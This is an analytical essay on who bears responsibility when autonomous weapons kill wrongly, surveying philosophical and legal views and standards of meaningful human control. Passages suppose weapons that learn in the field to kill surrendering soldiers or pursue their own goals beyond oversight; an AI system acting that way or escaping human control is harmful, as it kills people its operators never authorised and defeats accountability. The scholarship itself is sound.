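Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa for many years. Simpson and Müller think Kony and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a task to someone who isn't competent to do it is negligent, whether it's giving a rifle to a child or car keys to an unaccompanied learner. They would say the same about giving a weapon's controls to a machine that almost understands what it's doing.

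They accept that a responsibility gap can exist elsewhere. In 1993, two ten-year-old boys in Britain murdered a toddler. If their parents couldn't reasonably have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully morally responsible for the death. A robot's case is different because somebody arms it and sends it to war, which no adult did with those boys.

This is a good reply to Sparrow's comparison, although Kony is an easy case, since he wanted his soldiers to kill unjustly. It is harder to show that an officer was negligent if she had good evidence that her weapon was competent.

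Sparrow may also underestimate how much programmers can predict. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017) argues that programmers control when and how a weapon learns, and that they can predict its "non-local behaviour", which presumably means its general pattern of behaviour rather than each action. For example, someone who writes a chess program can't predict its next move, but she knows that it will try to win and won't move a rook diagonally.

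Knowing a weapon's pattern of errors is enough for some kinds of blame. If programmers know that a weapon mistakes one ambulance in twenty for an army truck and deliver it without telling anyone, they deserve blame for the ambulances it hits, even though they couldn't have predicted which ones. But a pattern that holds in testing may not hold in battle. Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can make recognition software misidentify it with high confidence, and engineers can't test for all of them.

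Himmelreich (2019) argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* that the argument for a responsibility gap wrongly assumes commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. A commander may not be able to control which building the weapon attacks, but she can prevent it from attacking any by not deploying it.

Schieman makes a broader objection in *The Soldier's Share*. Sparrow thinks that if an agent acts autonomously, for its own ends, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. But war is collective, and soldiers fight for the ends of a political community. By Sparrow's standard, no soldier has ever acted autonomously in war, yet we blame both soldiers and their commanders for wrongful killing.

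Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape of a fourteen-year-old girl and murdered her, her parents and her six-year-old sister. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and had written on a mental-health screening form that he had no other interests. The Army left him on duty with a weapon anyway. Schieman thinks Green's superiors deserve blame as well, and that they would have been negligent even if he had never killed anyone. This doesn't make Green any less guilty, because blame isn't a fixed amount that they have to divide.

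Like Green, a machine without moral understanding can't be trusted to see why it shouldn't kill someone. Schieman infers that commanders have to restrict what it does. From the late 1970s, the US Navy had a mine called Captor that released a torpedo when it detected a sound it classified as a Russian submarine's. The mine couldn't detect whether the two countries were at war, so the Navy's officers had to decide when and where to lay it. Schieman suggests treating more sophisticated machines like teenagers, whom the law allows to do only some of the things adults can, and giving them less freedom than they seem able to handle.

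His argument shows that a killer's independence doesn't automatically excuse his superiors. But Green's superiors deserve blame largely because they ignored obvious warnings, and Sparrow's aircraft might not give any. If its commander tested it thoroughly and restricted it sensibly, it's harder to say what she did wrong. Schieman accepts that command has always been a heavy burden and answers Sparrow's complaint with "so much the worse for fairness". That may be a good reason to make commanders accountable, but an army's need to hold someone accountable doesn't make a commander blameworthy if blaming her would be unfair.

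### Accepting the blame in advance

Perhaps it would be fair to hold someone responsible for what autonomous weapons do if she had agreed to it beforehand. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept that neither the programmers nor the machine could be blamed for what Sparrow's robots do. They propose that someone of very high rank, such as a president or a general, could accept responsibility before the robots go to war, in what they call a "blank check". She would have to agree freely, knowing that the robots make their own decisions. She would then take the blame and the praise for whatever they did, even if her agreement was her only causal connection to it.

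Under the proposal, the families of the dead would know whom to hold responsible, and the person who had signed would have a strong reason to make sure the robots behaved well. If nobody was willing to sign, the army shouldn't deploy them. Champagne and Tonkens compare the person who signs to a ship's captain, who accepts responsibility for her officers' actions as part of the job. They argue that Sparrow has overlooked this option, but they don't endorse using such robots.

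Agreeing to something in advance can create a debt, but it doesn't seem to make you blameworthy. If you guarantee your brother's loan and he stops paying, you owe the bank money even though you did nothing wrong. If you volunteered to serve his sentence for burglary, a court that accepted would be imprisoning an innocent person. Champagne and Tonkens themselves say that their proposal works like scapegoating without the arbitrariness. Consent makes this less unfair to the scapegoat, but she is still being blamed for something she didn't do.

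The president in their example signs the blank check and also decides to deploy the robots. If that decision was reckless, she would deserve blame even if she had signed nothing. If she had excellent reasons to trust the robots, her signature gives her less reason to complain when she loses her office, but it didn't make her guilty of a massacre when one of them bombed a surrendering column. The blank check therefore settles who is accountable but not who deserves blame, which was the harder part of Sparrow's problem.

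The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard also want people to accept responsibility in advance, but not as a condition of holding an office, because they think that could produce scapegoats. They want responsibility to be attributed justifiably and fairly, and the person to accept it as a judgement of her own moral character. Normally this requires that she intended the outcome, helped to cause it and understood what might happen. Unpredictable weapons make all three conditions harder to meet.

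Taddeo and Blanchard call their solution a *moral gambit*. Someone who designs, develops or uses an autonomous weapon knows that it may do something nobody foresaw. She does what she can to limit the harm, hopes nothing goes wrong, and accepts responsibility if something does. She has to do this voluntarily, so no superior can order her to. Taddeo and Blanchard also want armies to give her software whose workings people can understand, records of how engineers developed the weapon, and regular audits, so that she knows what risk she is taking.

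However, Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because taking it with a lethal weapon would mean gambling with other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack, so nobody may bet that a weapon won't select them. Combatants may have given up their right not to be killed, but they think combatants did so on the understanding that the enemy would kill them intentionally and within the rules, not because someone had lost a bet. For weapons meant to kill people, Taddeo and Blanchard therefore reach much the same conclusion as Sparrow.

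That conclusion may rule out too much, because artillery crews also risk other people's lives every time they fire. The line between lethal and non-lethal weapons is also uncertain. Taddeo and Blanchard draw it by purpose, so a weapon sent to destroy equipment can count as non-lethal even if it might kill someone. A drone looking for propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia could count as non-lethal if its operators only wanted to destroy the fuel. Taddeo and Blanchard would presumably still condemn the strike, since they also require armies to minimize the risk of killing anyone.

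Accepting responsibility in advance doesn't seem to make blame more deserved, either. Suppose two officers launch identical weapons after identical tests, and each weapon destroys a clinic. One officer had accepted responsibility for whatever happened, and the other had refused. It would be odd if the one who refused deserved less blame. We might admire the one who accepted for being willing to face the consequences, but if either is to blame, it is for taking a risk she shouldn't have taken.

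### Which weapons still leave a gap

Weapons like the Harpy and the drones that hit Zaporizhzhia don't leave the responsibility gap Sparrow had in mind, because they only match patterns that people gave them. They can surprise their operators, as a shell can, but whoever launches them accepts a well-known kind of error. Champagne and Tonkens stress that Sparrow's argument covers few robots, only those that can choose their own goals but can't feel pleasure or pain. No one has reported a weapon like that in Ukraine.

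Even simple weapons will cause some deaths for which nobody deserves blame, because people can take every reasonable precaution and still be unlucky. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a responsibility gap isn't necessarily a problem, and that seems right for these deaths, provided somebody still has to investigate and explain them. Simpson and Müller point out that a drug company may owe compensation for a rare side effect even if it was right to sell the drug. An army could also owe compensation to a family whose house it hit by mistake.

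Weapons that keep learning in the field are more troubling. Suppose fighters hide rifles under white sheets, and after a few weeks the weapon learns to treat anyone holding white cloth as a threat. It then kills soldiers trying to surrender. An officer who let it learn for weeks without checking it would deserve blame, but she might not if she had it retested every Monday and it changed on a Thursday. An army could avoid most of this gap in responsibility by turning off learning before each mission, and its leaders would deserve some blame if they had no good reason not to.

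The responsibility gap is hardest to close for a weapon that acts on its own goals, can't deserve blame, and has behaved well for so long that trusting it is reasonable. If a sergeant with a spotless record murders prisoners, he is to blame even if his officers aren't, but if such a weapon kills them, there may be nobody to blame. Testing makes such a killing less likely but doesn't close the gap, because the longer the weapon behaves well, the better the commander's excuse if it does something terrible.

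## The argument that responsibility moves to other people

Today's autonomous weapons follow instructions, so some military ethicists infer that when one kills the wrong person, responsibility passes from the soldier who would have pulled the trigger to the people who designed the weapon, set its limits and authorised the attack. Lukas Filler defends this view in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a May 2026 chapter that deals mainly with American commanders.

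### Delegating an attack

Filler thinks a commander can delegate the execution of an attack but not the responsibility for it. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Weapons have never had intentions. The intention to use force belongs to the person who authorises it.
2. A commander who has someone or something else carry out an attack remains responsible for it.
3. An autonomous weapon that stays within the limits its commander set is carrying out his attack.
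4. So he is responsible for what it does within those limits.
5. If an army can't say who is responsible for a killing, the cause is a deliberate or negligent choice by the institution, and not the technology.

Filler bases the second premise on naval practice. If a warship's crew negligently causes a collision while the captain is asleep in her cabin, the US Navy relieves her of command. He adds that the Navy removes captains who haven't built a crew that acts responsibly without constant supervision, though it doesn't punish captains for every failure.

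An autonomous weapon may act too fast for anyone to step in, so Filler looks for responsibility "upstream", in the weapon's design, the rules of engagement and the decision to authorise its use. Commanders then have to define more exactly beforehand what they want, and learn what data the engineers trained the weapon on and how it tends to fail. For example, software that learned in cities to flag certain behaviour as hostile may flag farmers going about their work. The software is then working as its makers intended, and Filler blames whoever relied on its certificate without thinking about where they were sending it. A commander who can't explain when and why a system is reliable, he writes, "has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it".

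Besides commanders, he holds developers responsible for flaws and biases they could have foreseen, operators for using the weapon sensibly in the circumstances, and states for the laws and institutions that govern it.

The captain's case supports the second premise better for accountability than for blame. Suppose she had trained her crew well, and the officer on watch caused the collision because he had drunk a bottle of gin that nobody knew he had. The Navy might still remove her, and she would certainly have to explain herself, but few people would blame her.

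The fifth premise has the same weakness. An army can always avoid a gap in accountability by deciding, before it uses a weapon, who will have to explain what the weapon does. It can also avoid many gaps in blame by following Filler's rule that nobody may use a weapon whose behaviour they can't reliably understand in the circumstances. (He thinks a simpler weapon is sometimes better for that reason.) But a careful commander can still be unlucky, and it would be odd to trace the resulting gap in blame to a negligent choice by the army.

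### Records and answers

Filler also distinguishes accountability from *traceability*, the ability to use a system's logs and data to reconstruct how it reached an output. An army could have a complete log of a strike without anyone ever having to explain the strike.

The strike on Zaporizhzhia is close to an example. Investigators could read the targeting code of recovered drones, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. But the code lists kinds of object, so reading it doesn't show which officer approved the petrol station as a target or require him to explain himself to the families of the dead.

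Filler thinks good records can still make accountability easier. Soldiers often can't say afterwards why they fired, because fear and haste affect both the decision and the memory of it. Software can store the information it used and the options it rejected. He is right about software that runs at a headquarters, but a drone that explodes on its target usually destroys its records. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when a drone flies behind enemy lines without a radio link, the side that launched it may be unable to find out what it detected or attacked, even after the strike. In Zaporizhzhia the surviving evidence ended up with the Ukrainians, who have good reason to publish it but can't summon the officers who launched the drones.

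### Whether precision makes operators more accountable

People sometimes defend new weapons by saying that precision doesn't reduce the operator's accountability, and may even increase it. They reason that accountability increases with control and foresight, and that precision gives the operator more of both.

This is convincing for a weapon that goes where a person points it. Suppose a bomber crew in an old war aims at a railway yard, and half its bombs land more than 300 metres away. If one hits a school, the crew can say that it drifted. If a guided bomb that normally lands within three metres hits the same school, the crew no longer has that excuse, because someone probably aimed at the school, typed the wrong coordinates or failed to maintain the bomb.

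A precise bomb lands where the planner aims it, but he still has to identify what is there. If he confuses a clinic with the barracks next door, the bomb will destroy the clinic more reliably than an imprecise one would.

A weapon that chooses its own target can be more precise and still leave its operator less able to foresee what it will hit. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* explains that engineers typically train such drones on thousands of images to recognise broad categories such as "military truck" or "person". Developers argue that the drones can find and identify objects more precisely than a remote pilot can in battle. Even if that is true, the drone's operator knows only that the target will probably be a truck, while a remote pilot knows which truck he is attacking.

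The first premise also conflates blame with accountability, the duty to explain what happened. Blame does depend on control and foresight, but an army can require someone to explain an attack she neither controlled nor foresaw, just as a bus company can require a manager to explain an accident. So the operator of an autonomous weapon can be as accountable as the operator of a guided missile but deserve less blame if the weapon hits the wrong truck. More of any blame would belong to the people who decided what the weapon should look for and where.

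Giordano and Annett (2026) warn in *Controlling Command* that an "illusion of precision and neutrality" can mask moral disengagement and encourage impunity. An officer who sees a score of 0.91 may take it for a measurement and feel that the decision to attack has already been made. Giordano and Annett want armies to authorise systems that give clear, explainable reasons. This would help an officer who has time to read them, but a clear reason can still be a bad one. For example, software might select a farmer's truck because it has green paint, six wheels and a canvas cover.

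### What the law requires of planners

A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Russia and Ukraine have both ratified, places the duty to take precautions on the people who plan or decide on an attack. They have to verify the target, choose weapons that limit harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military.

People can do much of the verifying before an autonomous weapon takes off, but nobody is watching an unsupervised drone in flight, so nobody can cancel its attack. The planners might have broken the law by choosing that drone if they could have used one with a radio link. If jamming made a link impossible, they could say that supervision wasn't feasible, but they would still need good grounds for attacking at all.

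Breaking this duty makes an attack unlawful, but it doesn't automatically make anyone a criminal.

### Who can be guilty of a crime

A person is guilty of a war crime only if she had a certain state of mind, called the mental element. Heller explains that a programmer or operator is criminally responsible if she uses an autonomous weapon intending to commit a war crime, or knowing that one is virtually certain to result. Under customary international law, recklessness is sometimes enough, meaning that she knew a crime might result and went ahead. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge.

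A court can't convict a soldier of a war crime if he made an honest mistake about the facts, even a grossly negligent one. For example, he might destroy a Red Cross ambulance because he believes it is an enemy tank. So criminal law already holds no one responsible for many wrongful deaths in war, whatever weapon caused them.

Heller thinks the number of people behind an autonomous weapon can make it easier to find someone with a guilty mind. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated the weapon didn't know it couldn't tell the two apart, but the programmer who tested it did. Heller says a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. That may be harder than he suggests, because aiding normally means helping someone else commit a crime, and the officer committed none. A prosecutor might have to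 argue instead that the programmer committed the crime through the officer.

*Command responsibility* covers superiors who fail to prevent or punish the crimes of their forces. A military commander is liable if he knew or should have known about the crimes. A civilian superior, such as an executive at a defence contractor, is liable only if he knew or consciously disregarded clear information. The prosecutor doesn't always need to name the person who committed the crime. In the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it was enough to show that the culprits belonged to a group under the superior's control. If one of twelve programmers deliberately removed a safeguard and nobody can tell which, their boss may still be liable.

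But command responsibility applies only when a person has committed a crime. A machine can't commit one, so if a drone kills farmers and nobody involved had a guilty mind, there was no crime for the commander to prevent.

### What a state owes

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under the 1977 protocol, each side in a war is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and a side that breaks the rules may have to pay compensation. If the attack on the petrol station was unlawful, Russia is responsible for it, regardless of who typed the address or what the software did next.

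State responsibility therefore closes much of the accountability gap in principle, but it has limits. A state is responsible only if it breached international law, and it may not have done so if planners took every feasible precaution and the drone still hit a civilian. International courts usually can't hear a case against a state without its consent, and a victim's family can rarely sue a foreign army. When a state does pay, the money comes from taxpayers who had no part in the attack.

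Some philosophers think that organisations can deserve blame as well as owe money. *AI and the future of IR* (2024) treats formal organisations as moral agents that can bear duties, and argues that machines don't yet qualify because they lack "reflexive autonomy". Treating organisations this way helps when an army behaves badly although each official did his job properly. If no procedure required anyone to test a drone on farm vehicles, we might blame the army for lacking one. But somebody usually wrote the procedures, and blaming the institution shouldn't excuse that person.

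### Whether machines change much

Heller concludes that autonomous weapons make little difference to criminal responsibility. He accepts that they will sometimes kill people in ways that nobody intended or foresaw, and that nobody will then be guilty. But this can also happen when soldiers attack. Wind can blow bombs aimed at a military base into a village, and dozens of civilians can arrive at an ammunition depot while a missile is in flight. He argues that this gap in responsibility counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap we already have with soldiers. He thinks that depends on which of them makes more of these mistakes, and critics have mostly looked only at the machines.

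Heller finds one gap that would be specific to autonomous weapons, which arises if a person is responsible for a crime, investigators can't identify him, and his group is outside any chain of command. He expects this to be very rare. He also thinks that someone who keeps using a weapon after it has behaved unpredictably, especially in a way that violated the law, can hardly plead ignorance the next time.

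Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that the law requires an intention behind a specific attack, while the operators of an autonomous weapon may choose only a category of target. A commander is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted if their weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. He wants enforceable duties for states that deploy unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them.

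His main example, the strike on Zaporizhzhia, isn't the best one for his argument. He asks who intended the three deaths, but a pilot who hit the same wall by accident wouldn't have intended them either. Humans alone chose the petrol station as the target, so a prosecutor could instead ask whether they knew it was a civilian object. Deliberately attacking a civilian object is a war crime even if nobody dies.

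The reply is stronger for a drone that searches a wide area. When a soldier says he mistook an ambulance for a tank, a court can test his story by asking how good the light was or what he said over the radio. If he saw the red cross, he is lying and may be guilty. When a drone makes the mistake, nobody had any belief about the ambulance, so a court has no such story to test. So some deaths that would have been crimes if a soldier had caused them become accidents.

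This matters even by Heller's own standard. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill ten people in a month, eight by honest mistake and two recklessly, and that drones would have wrongly killed nine, without anyone acting recklessly. With drones, fewer people die, but the deaths for which a court can convict nobody rise from eight to nine. If the drones had killed only six, both numbers would have fallen. Heller is right to compare the machines with soldiers, but he can't assume that the gap shrinks whenever the machines wrongly kill fewer people.

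Making companies liable would close some of this gap, though it isn't obvious which companies should be liable. Nvidia made the computers in the Molniya drones, but The Insider reports that resellers offer these computers widely and that Nvidia says it can't track each one. Whoever trained the software to recognise propane tanks is a much better candidate, because they could see what the software was for.

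States haven't agreed on any of this. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) lists the erosion of accountability among the risks of these weapons. The experts' draft that governments took to Geneva in November covers human control before and during an attack, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that only the instructions given before launch matter once jamming cuts the link, and that the draft assigns no responsibility to companies. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts may still recommend a binding instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which would make something like Filler's rule for commanders an obligation on states.

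### One truck and three weapons

Suppose a farming cooperative has bought an old army truck. The truck is still green, and one side in a war uses the same model to carry shells. One night, the other side's army destroys the truck while it is taking seed potatoes to a village, killing the driver and his niece. Who is responsible for their deaths depends partly on how the army attacked.

In the first version, an operator watches the truck on a screen for four minutes, decides that it is carrying shells and marks it. Software then steers a missile into it. An inquiry can ask why she believed this particular truck was carrying shells. She is to blame if she saw sacks of potatoes and said nothing, and an intelligence officer is to blame if he knew about the cooperative's purchase and forgot to tell her. The missile's developers bear little blame, since it hit the truck she marked.

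In the second version, a decision-support system finds the truck, gives it a score of 0.91 and puts it on a list. The operator looks at a photograph and approves the strike. She is still responsible for the strike, but she relied on the software to identify the truck, so its developers have to explain why it can't tell an army truck from one the army has sold. If her commander expected her to get through sixty proposals an hour, he has to explain why he thought a minute was enough for each. Experiments can partly show how well people check a machine's suggestions under such conditions.

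In the third version, the commander authorises a drone to attack military trucks in one district between midnight and four in the morning. The operator enters these limits and launches the drone. Nobody looks at the cooperative's truck before the drone hits it.

| | Guided missile | Approved recommendation | Autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Judging that this truck was military | Approving this truck, and any checks she could have made | Entering the limits correctly and passing on what she knew |
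| Commander | Authorising the attack, and how carefully operators must look | The same, and the number of proposals she had to check | The kind of target, the district and the hours |
| Developers and testers | Whether the missile hits what the operator marks | How the software identifies and ranks trucks, and what they told the army about its errors | How the drone identifies trucks, and what they told the army about its errors |
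| State | Any breach of the law by its forces | Any breach of the law by its forces | Any breach of the law by its forces |

The table lists what each person has to explain. Whether they deserve blame depends on what they knew and could have done. If everyone made honest mistakes, a court would probably convict nobody in any of the three versions.

With the drone, nobody judged that this particular truck was military, so nobody has to explain that judgment. But the commander may have known a lot about trucks in general. Suppose the district has fifty trucks of this model, and he knows that five belong to farmers. The drone can't tell them apart, so each strike has a one-in-ten chance of hitting a farmer's truck. If he sends twenty drones and each destroys a different truck, he should expect about two of those trucks to be farmers'. The chance that they hit no farmer's truck is about 7%, so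 he can be fairly sure that some farmers will die, even though he doesn't know which ones.

This is enough to blame the commander. His inability to foresee this particular driver's death would be a poor excuse, and if he could have had somebody check each truck by video, he didn't take all feasible precautions. Criminal liability is less clear. A prosecutor who treats each launch as a separate attack can show that he accepted a 10% risk. If she can treat the twenty launches as one attack, she can show that he knew civilian deaths were very likely. The launches look like a series of mistakes when treated separately but like a decision to kill some farmers when treated as one attack, so much of the dispute between Heller and Castellanos-Jankiewicz depends on which view a court would accept.

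### What "merely" leaves out

Automation could make war more moral even if it only moves responsibility to other people, though critics sometimes conclude otherwise. Suppose missile crews destroy twenty farmers' trucks a year by mistake, and the drones that replace them destroy eight. Twelve drivers survive who would have died, and they have little reason to care who answers for the other eight deaths. Filler makes a related point against officers who would avoid AI to remain morally blameless. If a commander knows that a new system would be more accurate and chooses a human process anyway, he accepts avoidable deaths "for the sake of moral safety".

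"Relocates" is also a little misleading, because it suggests that the same responsibility passes to someone else. A commander who authorises a missile strike is already responsible for authorising it. When he sends out a drone instead, he takes on a new decision about what kinds of target it may attack. Whether this is an improvement depends on how well he makes that decision.

The commander has some advantages over a soldier at the front. He can decide in a quiet room, ask a lawyer, sleep on it and change his mind. Lewis thought the reforms in Afghanistan worked largely because they moved judgments earlier in this way. The commander's decision also leaves better evidence than a soldier's glance at a truck, which produces no document. If he has written down that drones may attack green six-wheeled trucks at night, an investigator can read the rule and ask why he thought it was safe.

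But someone who decides early decides without seeing what happens later. Suppose the commander sets his limits on Monday, and on Tuesday the villagers flee in trucks borrowed from the cooperative. A soldier watching the road might notice mattresses tied to the roofs, but the commander had no reason on Monday to tell the drone to look for them. His mistakes also last longer. A soldier who misjudges one truck may look harder at the next, while every drone with the same instructions will repeat the commander's error until someone notices and corrects it.

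The other difficulty is that many people contribute to each killing. Filler shares Renic and Schwarz's worry that people who each do a small technical part stop feeling responsible for the death. The New York Times' *The ‘Killer Robots’ Are Us* (2018), an opinion piece by a military ethicist who served in Iraq, argues that every collective action raises the problem of sharing out blame, including those behind the Challenger disaster and the BP oil spill. It objects more to describing these weapons as acting without human control, because that may absolve programmers and officers. Headlines like Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) do describe the drone as the killer, but headlines about ordinary missiles use the same wording, and few readers conclude that nobody fired the missiles.

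Automation could make this old problem worse. Suppose a developer knows that the drones confuse army trucks with trucks the army has sold, and an intelligence officer knows that farmers have bought five. Neither knows that the drones will kill farmers. Heller's point that one of many contributors may have guilty knowledge doesn't apply here, because each has only half of it. Filler would say that the commander had a duty to ask them both, and that an army that gives nobody the job of asking has made the kind of negligent choice he means.

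Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that some groups of people and AI systems leave a problem that no such reform can solve. They set four conditions for a scheme that divides responsibility among individuals:

- Nobody is responsible for an outcome they didn't help to cause.
- Nobody's responsibility is greater than their ability to predict the outcome.
- For every type of outcome, at least one individual has more than a trivial share.
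- The shares add up to the whole, with nothing left over.

In their mathematical model, no scheme can meet all four conditions once the AI systems are autonomous enough and people and machines influence each other in a loop. Much of the tension is between the second condition and the last. As a rough illustration, suppose three people helped to cause a death, and each could have predicted it only well enough to deserve at most a fifth of the responsibility. Their shares add up to at most three fifths, so at least two fifths belongs to nobody.

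The theorem is about AI agents in general and was tested on 3,000 computer-generated groups. It doesn't clearly apply to a drone that flies without a radio link, because no loop connects the drone and its operators during the attack. A headquarters whose software keeps adjusting to what officers approve would fit the model better. The last condition is also open to doubt. Simpson and Müller's example of a bridge destroyed by a freak flood suggests that some deaths leave responsibility that nobody bears, and that this can be acceptable. The paper that presents the theorem suggests holding groups responsible together, as courts sometimes do when several defendants cause one injury.

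Responsibility can also wrongly move to the person with the least power over what happened. Filler expects some senior leaders to plead that they lacked knowledge or control, which leaves operators to take the blame for systems they didn't choose and couldn't stop. An army shifts responsibility this way if it punishes the operator who launched the drone and promotes the commander who drew the district.

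### Answering for a death and answering to someone

Elke Schwarz thinks that even a perfect allocation of responsibility would leave out something important. In her September 2026 essay *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, she complains that work on "responsible AI" mostly asks how to build systems that comply with the law and turn responsibility into design requirements. She considers this work important but notes that an attack can be lawful without being ethical, and she fears that the phrase "responsible AI" is leaving the word "ethics" with little meaning.

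Schwarz traces "responsibility" to Latin words meaning "again" and "to pledge", so to be responsible is to answer a person who addresses you. She sees it as a relation between people, in which those affected by force count as human beings and not as data points. The table above lists who answers *for* the truck, but not who answers *to* the driver's family. Schwarz also wants us to spend less time asking how to make weapons comply with the law and more time asking whether what we are doing is likely to lead to a more violent future.

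The history of a word doesn't prove much about what people owe each other. The relation she describes was also weak long before AI. An artillery crew shelling a wood ten kilometres away doesn't address anyone in it, so her objection applies to much of modern war. The legal work she finds too narrow is often necessary for what she wants, because the driver's family can't get an answer until somebody has established who authorised the strike.

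Still, an army could name a responsible person in every cell of the table and compensate the family by bank transfer without ever speaking to them. Filler would probably dislike that too. He says legal compliance is no substitute for judgment, and that a leader should feel the moral weight of a killing even when it was justified. But he is mostly concerned with the commander's conscience and the army's procedures, whereas Schwarz is concerned with the people harmed.

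An army could do more for a victim's family by requiring whoever was responsible to meet them and explain. The operator who launched a missile could tell them what she saw on her screen and why she mistook their truck for an army truck. If an autonomous drone made the strike, the commander could only tell them why he had thought the drone was good enough to attack trucks of that kind.

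## Whether people who supervise machines still decide and still answer

An operator who approves a strike can explain it to a victim's family only if she looked at the target and could have said no. Armies often promise that a person will approve every attack that AI proposes, but this means little if that person has no time to examine the target or no useful information about it.

### Control, authority and responsibility

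*Human control* is a person's practical ability to understand, limit and stop a weapon's use of force. *Human authority* means that a person, not a machine, has the standing to decide to use lethal force. Someone can have one without the other. A hacker who takes over an army's drone controls it but has no authority to fire it. A lieutenant in charge of an air-defence gun may have full authority over every shot but almost no control, because her screen shows each target for two seconds and the gun then fires unless she objects.

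If the gun shoots down an airliner, the lieutenant will have to explain why, so she is accountable. But it would be unfair to blame her much if nobody could have recognised an airliner in two seconds. More of the blame would belong to whoever chose to give her only two seconds. Her army could still truthfully say that a human supervised the gun.

### What control requires

Campaigners and many governments want human control to be "meaningful", and researchers have spent over a decade working out what that requires. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) said that operators should make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether an attack is lawful. They also wanted engineers to test the weapon and armies to train the people who use it. Later proposals mostly develop these ideas, and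 four requirements come up repeatedly.

The operator has to *understand* the weapon and the situation. She should know what the weapon looks for, what it tends to mistake for a target, and who is likely to be nearby, but she doesn't need to read its code. A driver can likewise know that a car takes longer to stop on ice without knowing how the brakes work. *Statement on Box V* (2026), from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, calls this "functional understanding" a key component of control.

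She also needs enough time to use what she knows, and the power to stop the attack. Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* summarises a proposal by the researcher Marcel Dickow that would let a person take back control at any moment.

Finally, there has to be a *traceable link* between what the weapon does and a person. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and to recognise her moral responsibility for its effects. iPRAW's *Focus on the Human-Machine Relations in LAWS*, by an international panel of researchers, adds that the operator needs enough control for the attack to reflect her intention. A log showing that she entered her password is not enough to meet either condition.

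An unsupervised drone fails Dickow's test as soon as it flies out of radio contact. Whether people still control it then depends on how effective the limits they set beforehand are. SIPRI (2020), a peace research institute in Stockholm, worked with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on what type and degree of control armies need in practice. Their answer included limits on what the weapon targets and on where and how long it operates. The philosopher Seumas Miller similarly argues that an unpredictable weapon can still be under meaningful human control.

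That is plausible if the commander would accept every likely outcome, as in Müller's example of a weapon released over the ocean. Over a town, the weapon might target a bus, which the commander would not accept. Limits also become outdated as the situation changes, which can take more than an hour at sea but less than ten minutes in a street.

Most of these proposals leave open which decisions a machine may never make. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) think this is the crucial problem, more important than training operators well.

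### The American wording

The United States avoids the word "control". The latest known revision of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, dates from January 2023 and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, explains that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not operate it by hand. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly lists the American phrase beside "significant" and "effective" control as one of several possible standards.

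"Appropriate" sensibly lets the standard vary with the weapon, because a ship's crew can't study each incoming missile, while an officer who wants to bomb a house can usually study it first. But the word sets no minimum for how long an officer must look at a target or what she must see, so it would be hard to prove that she had fallen short.

Some of the directive's other requirements are firmer. A weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request input from the operator. Engineers have to test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials have to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

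### Certifying the weapon beforehand

Heller would also put most of the human judgment before the battle. He doubts that a tired, biased person watching a screen makes attacks more lawful. He would rather states test a weapon and certify it for conditions in which it reliably obeys the law. Regulators certify an airliner's autopilot in much the same way, and the captain doesn't have to approve each adjustment it makes.

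His doubt about supervisors needs a qualification, because a supervisor who can only reject targets can't add a wrong one. If five of a machine's 100 proposed targets are wrong and she rejects one of those five, four remain. But she may also reject lawful targets or respond too late to stop an incoming missile, and either can lead to deaths on her own side.

The greater danger is that the army expects too much of the person supervising the weapon. It might insist on an error rate of 2% for an unsupervised weapon but accept 5% for this one because she will be checking its targets. If she catches only one error in five, the supervised weapon wrongly hits four targets in 100, twice as many as the more accurate weapon would hit unsupervised.

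A weapon's certificate can go out of date even if the weapon never changes, because its surroundings can change, for example when farmers start buying old army trucks. The state that certifies the weapon is usually also the one that wants to use it.

Testing and supervision catch different mistakes, so an army can use both. Testers can run thousands of trials to measure how often a weapon confuses ambulances with trucks, which no operator could learn in one evening. But the operator may be the only person who can see that a wedding party is using the road that night.

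### How people treat a machine's advice

Psychologists have begun to measure how well people check a machine when the decision is whether to kill. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with more than 500 participants. One of the researchers, Alan Wagner, had earlier worked with Arkin on the responsibility advisor.

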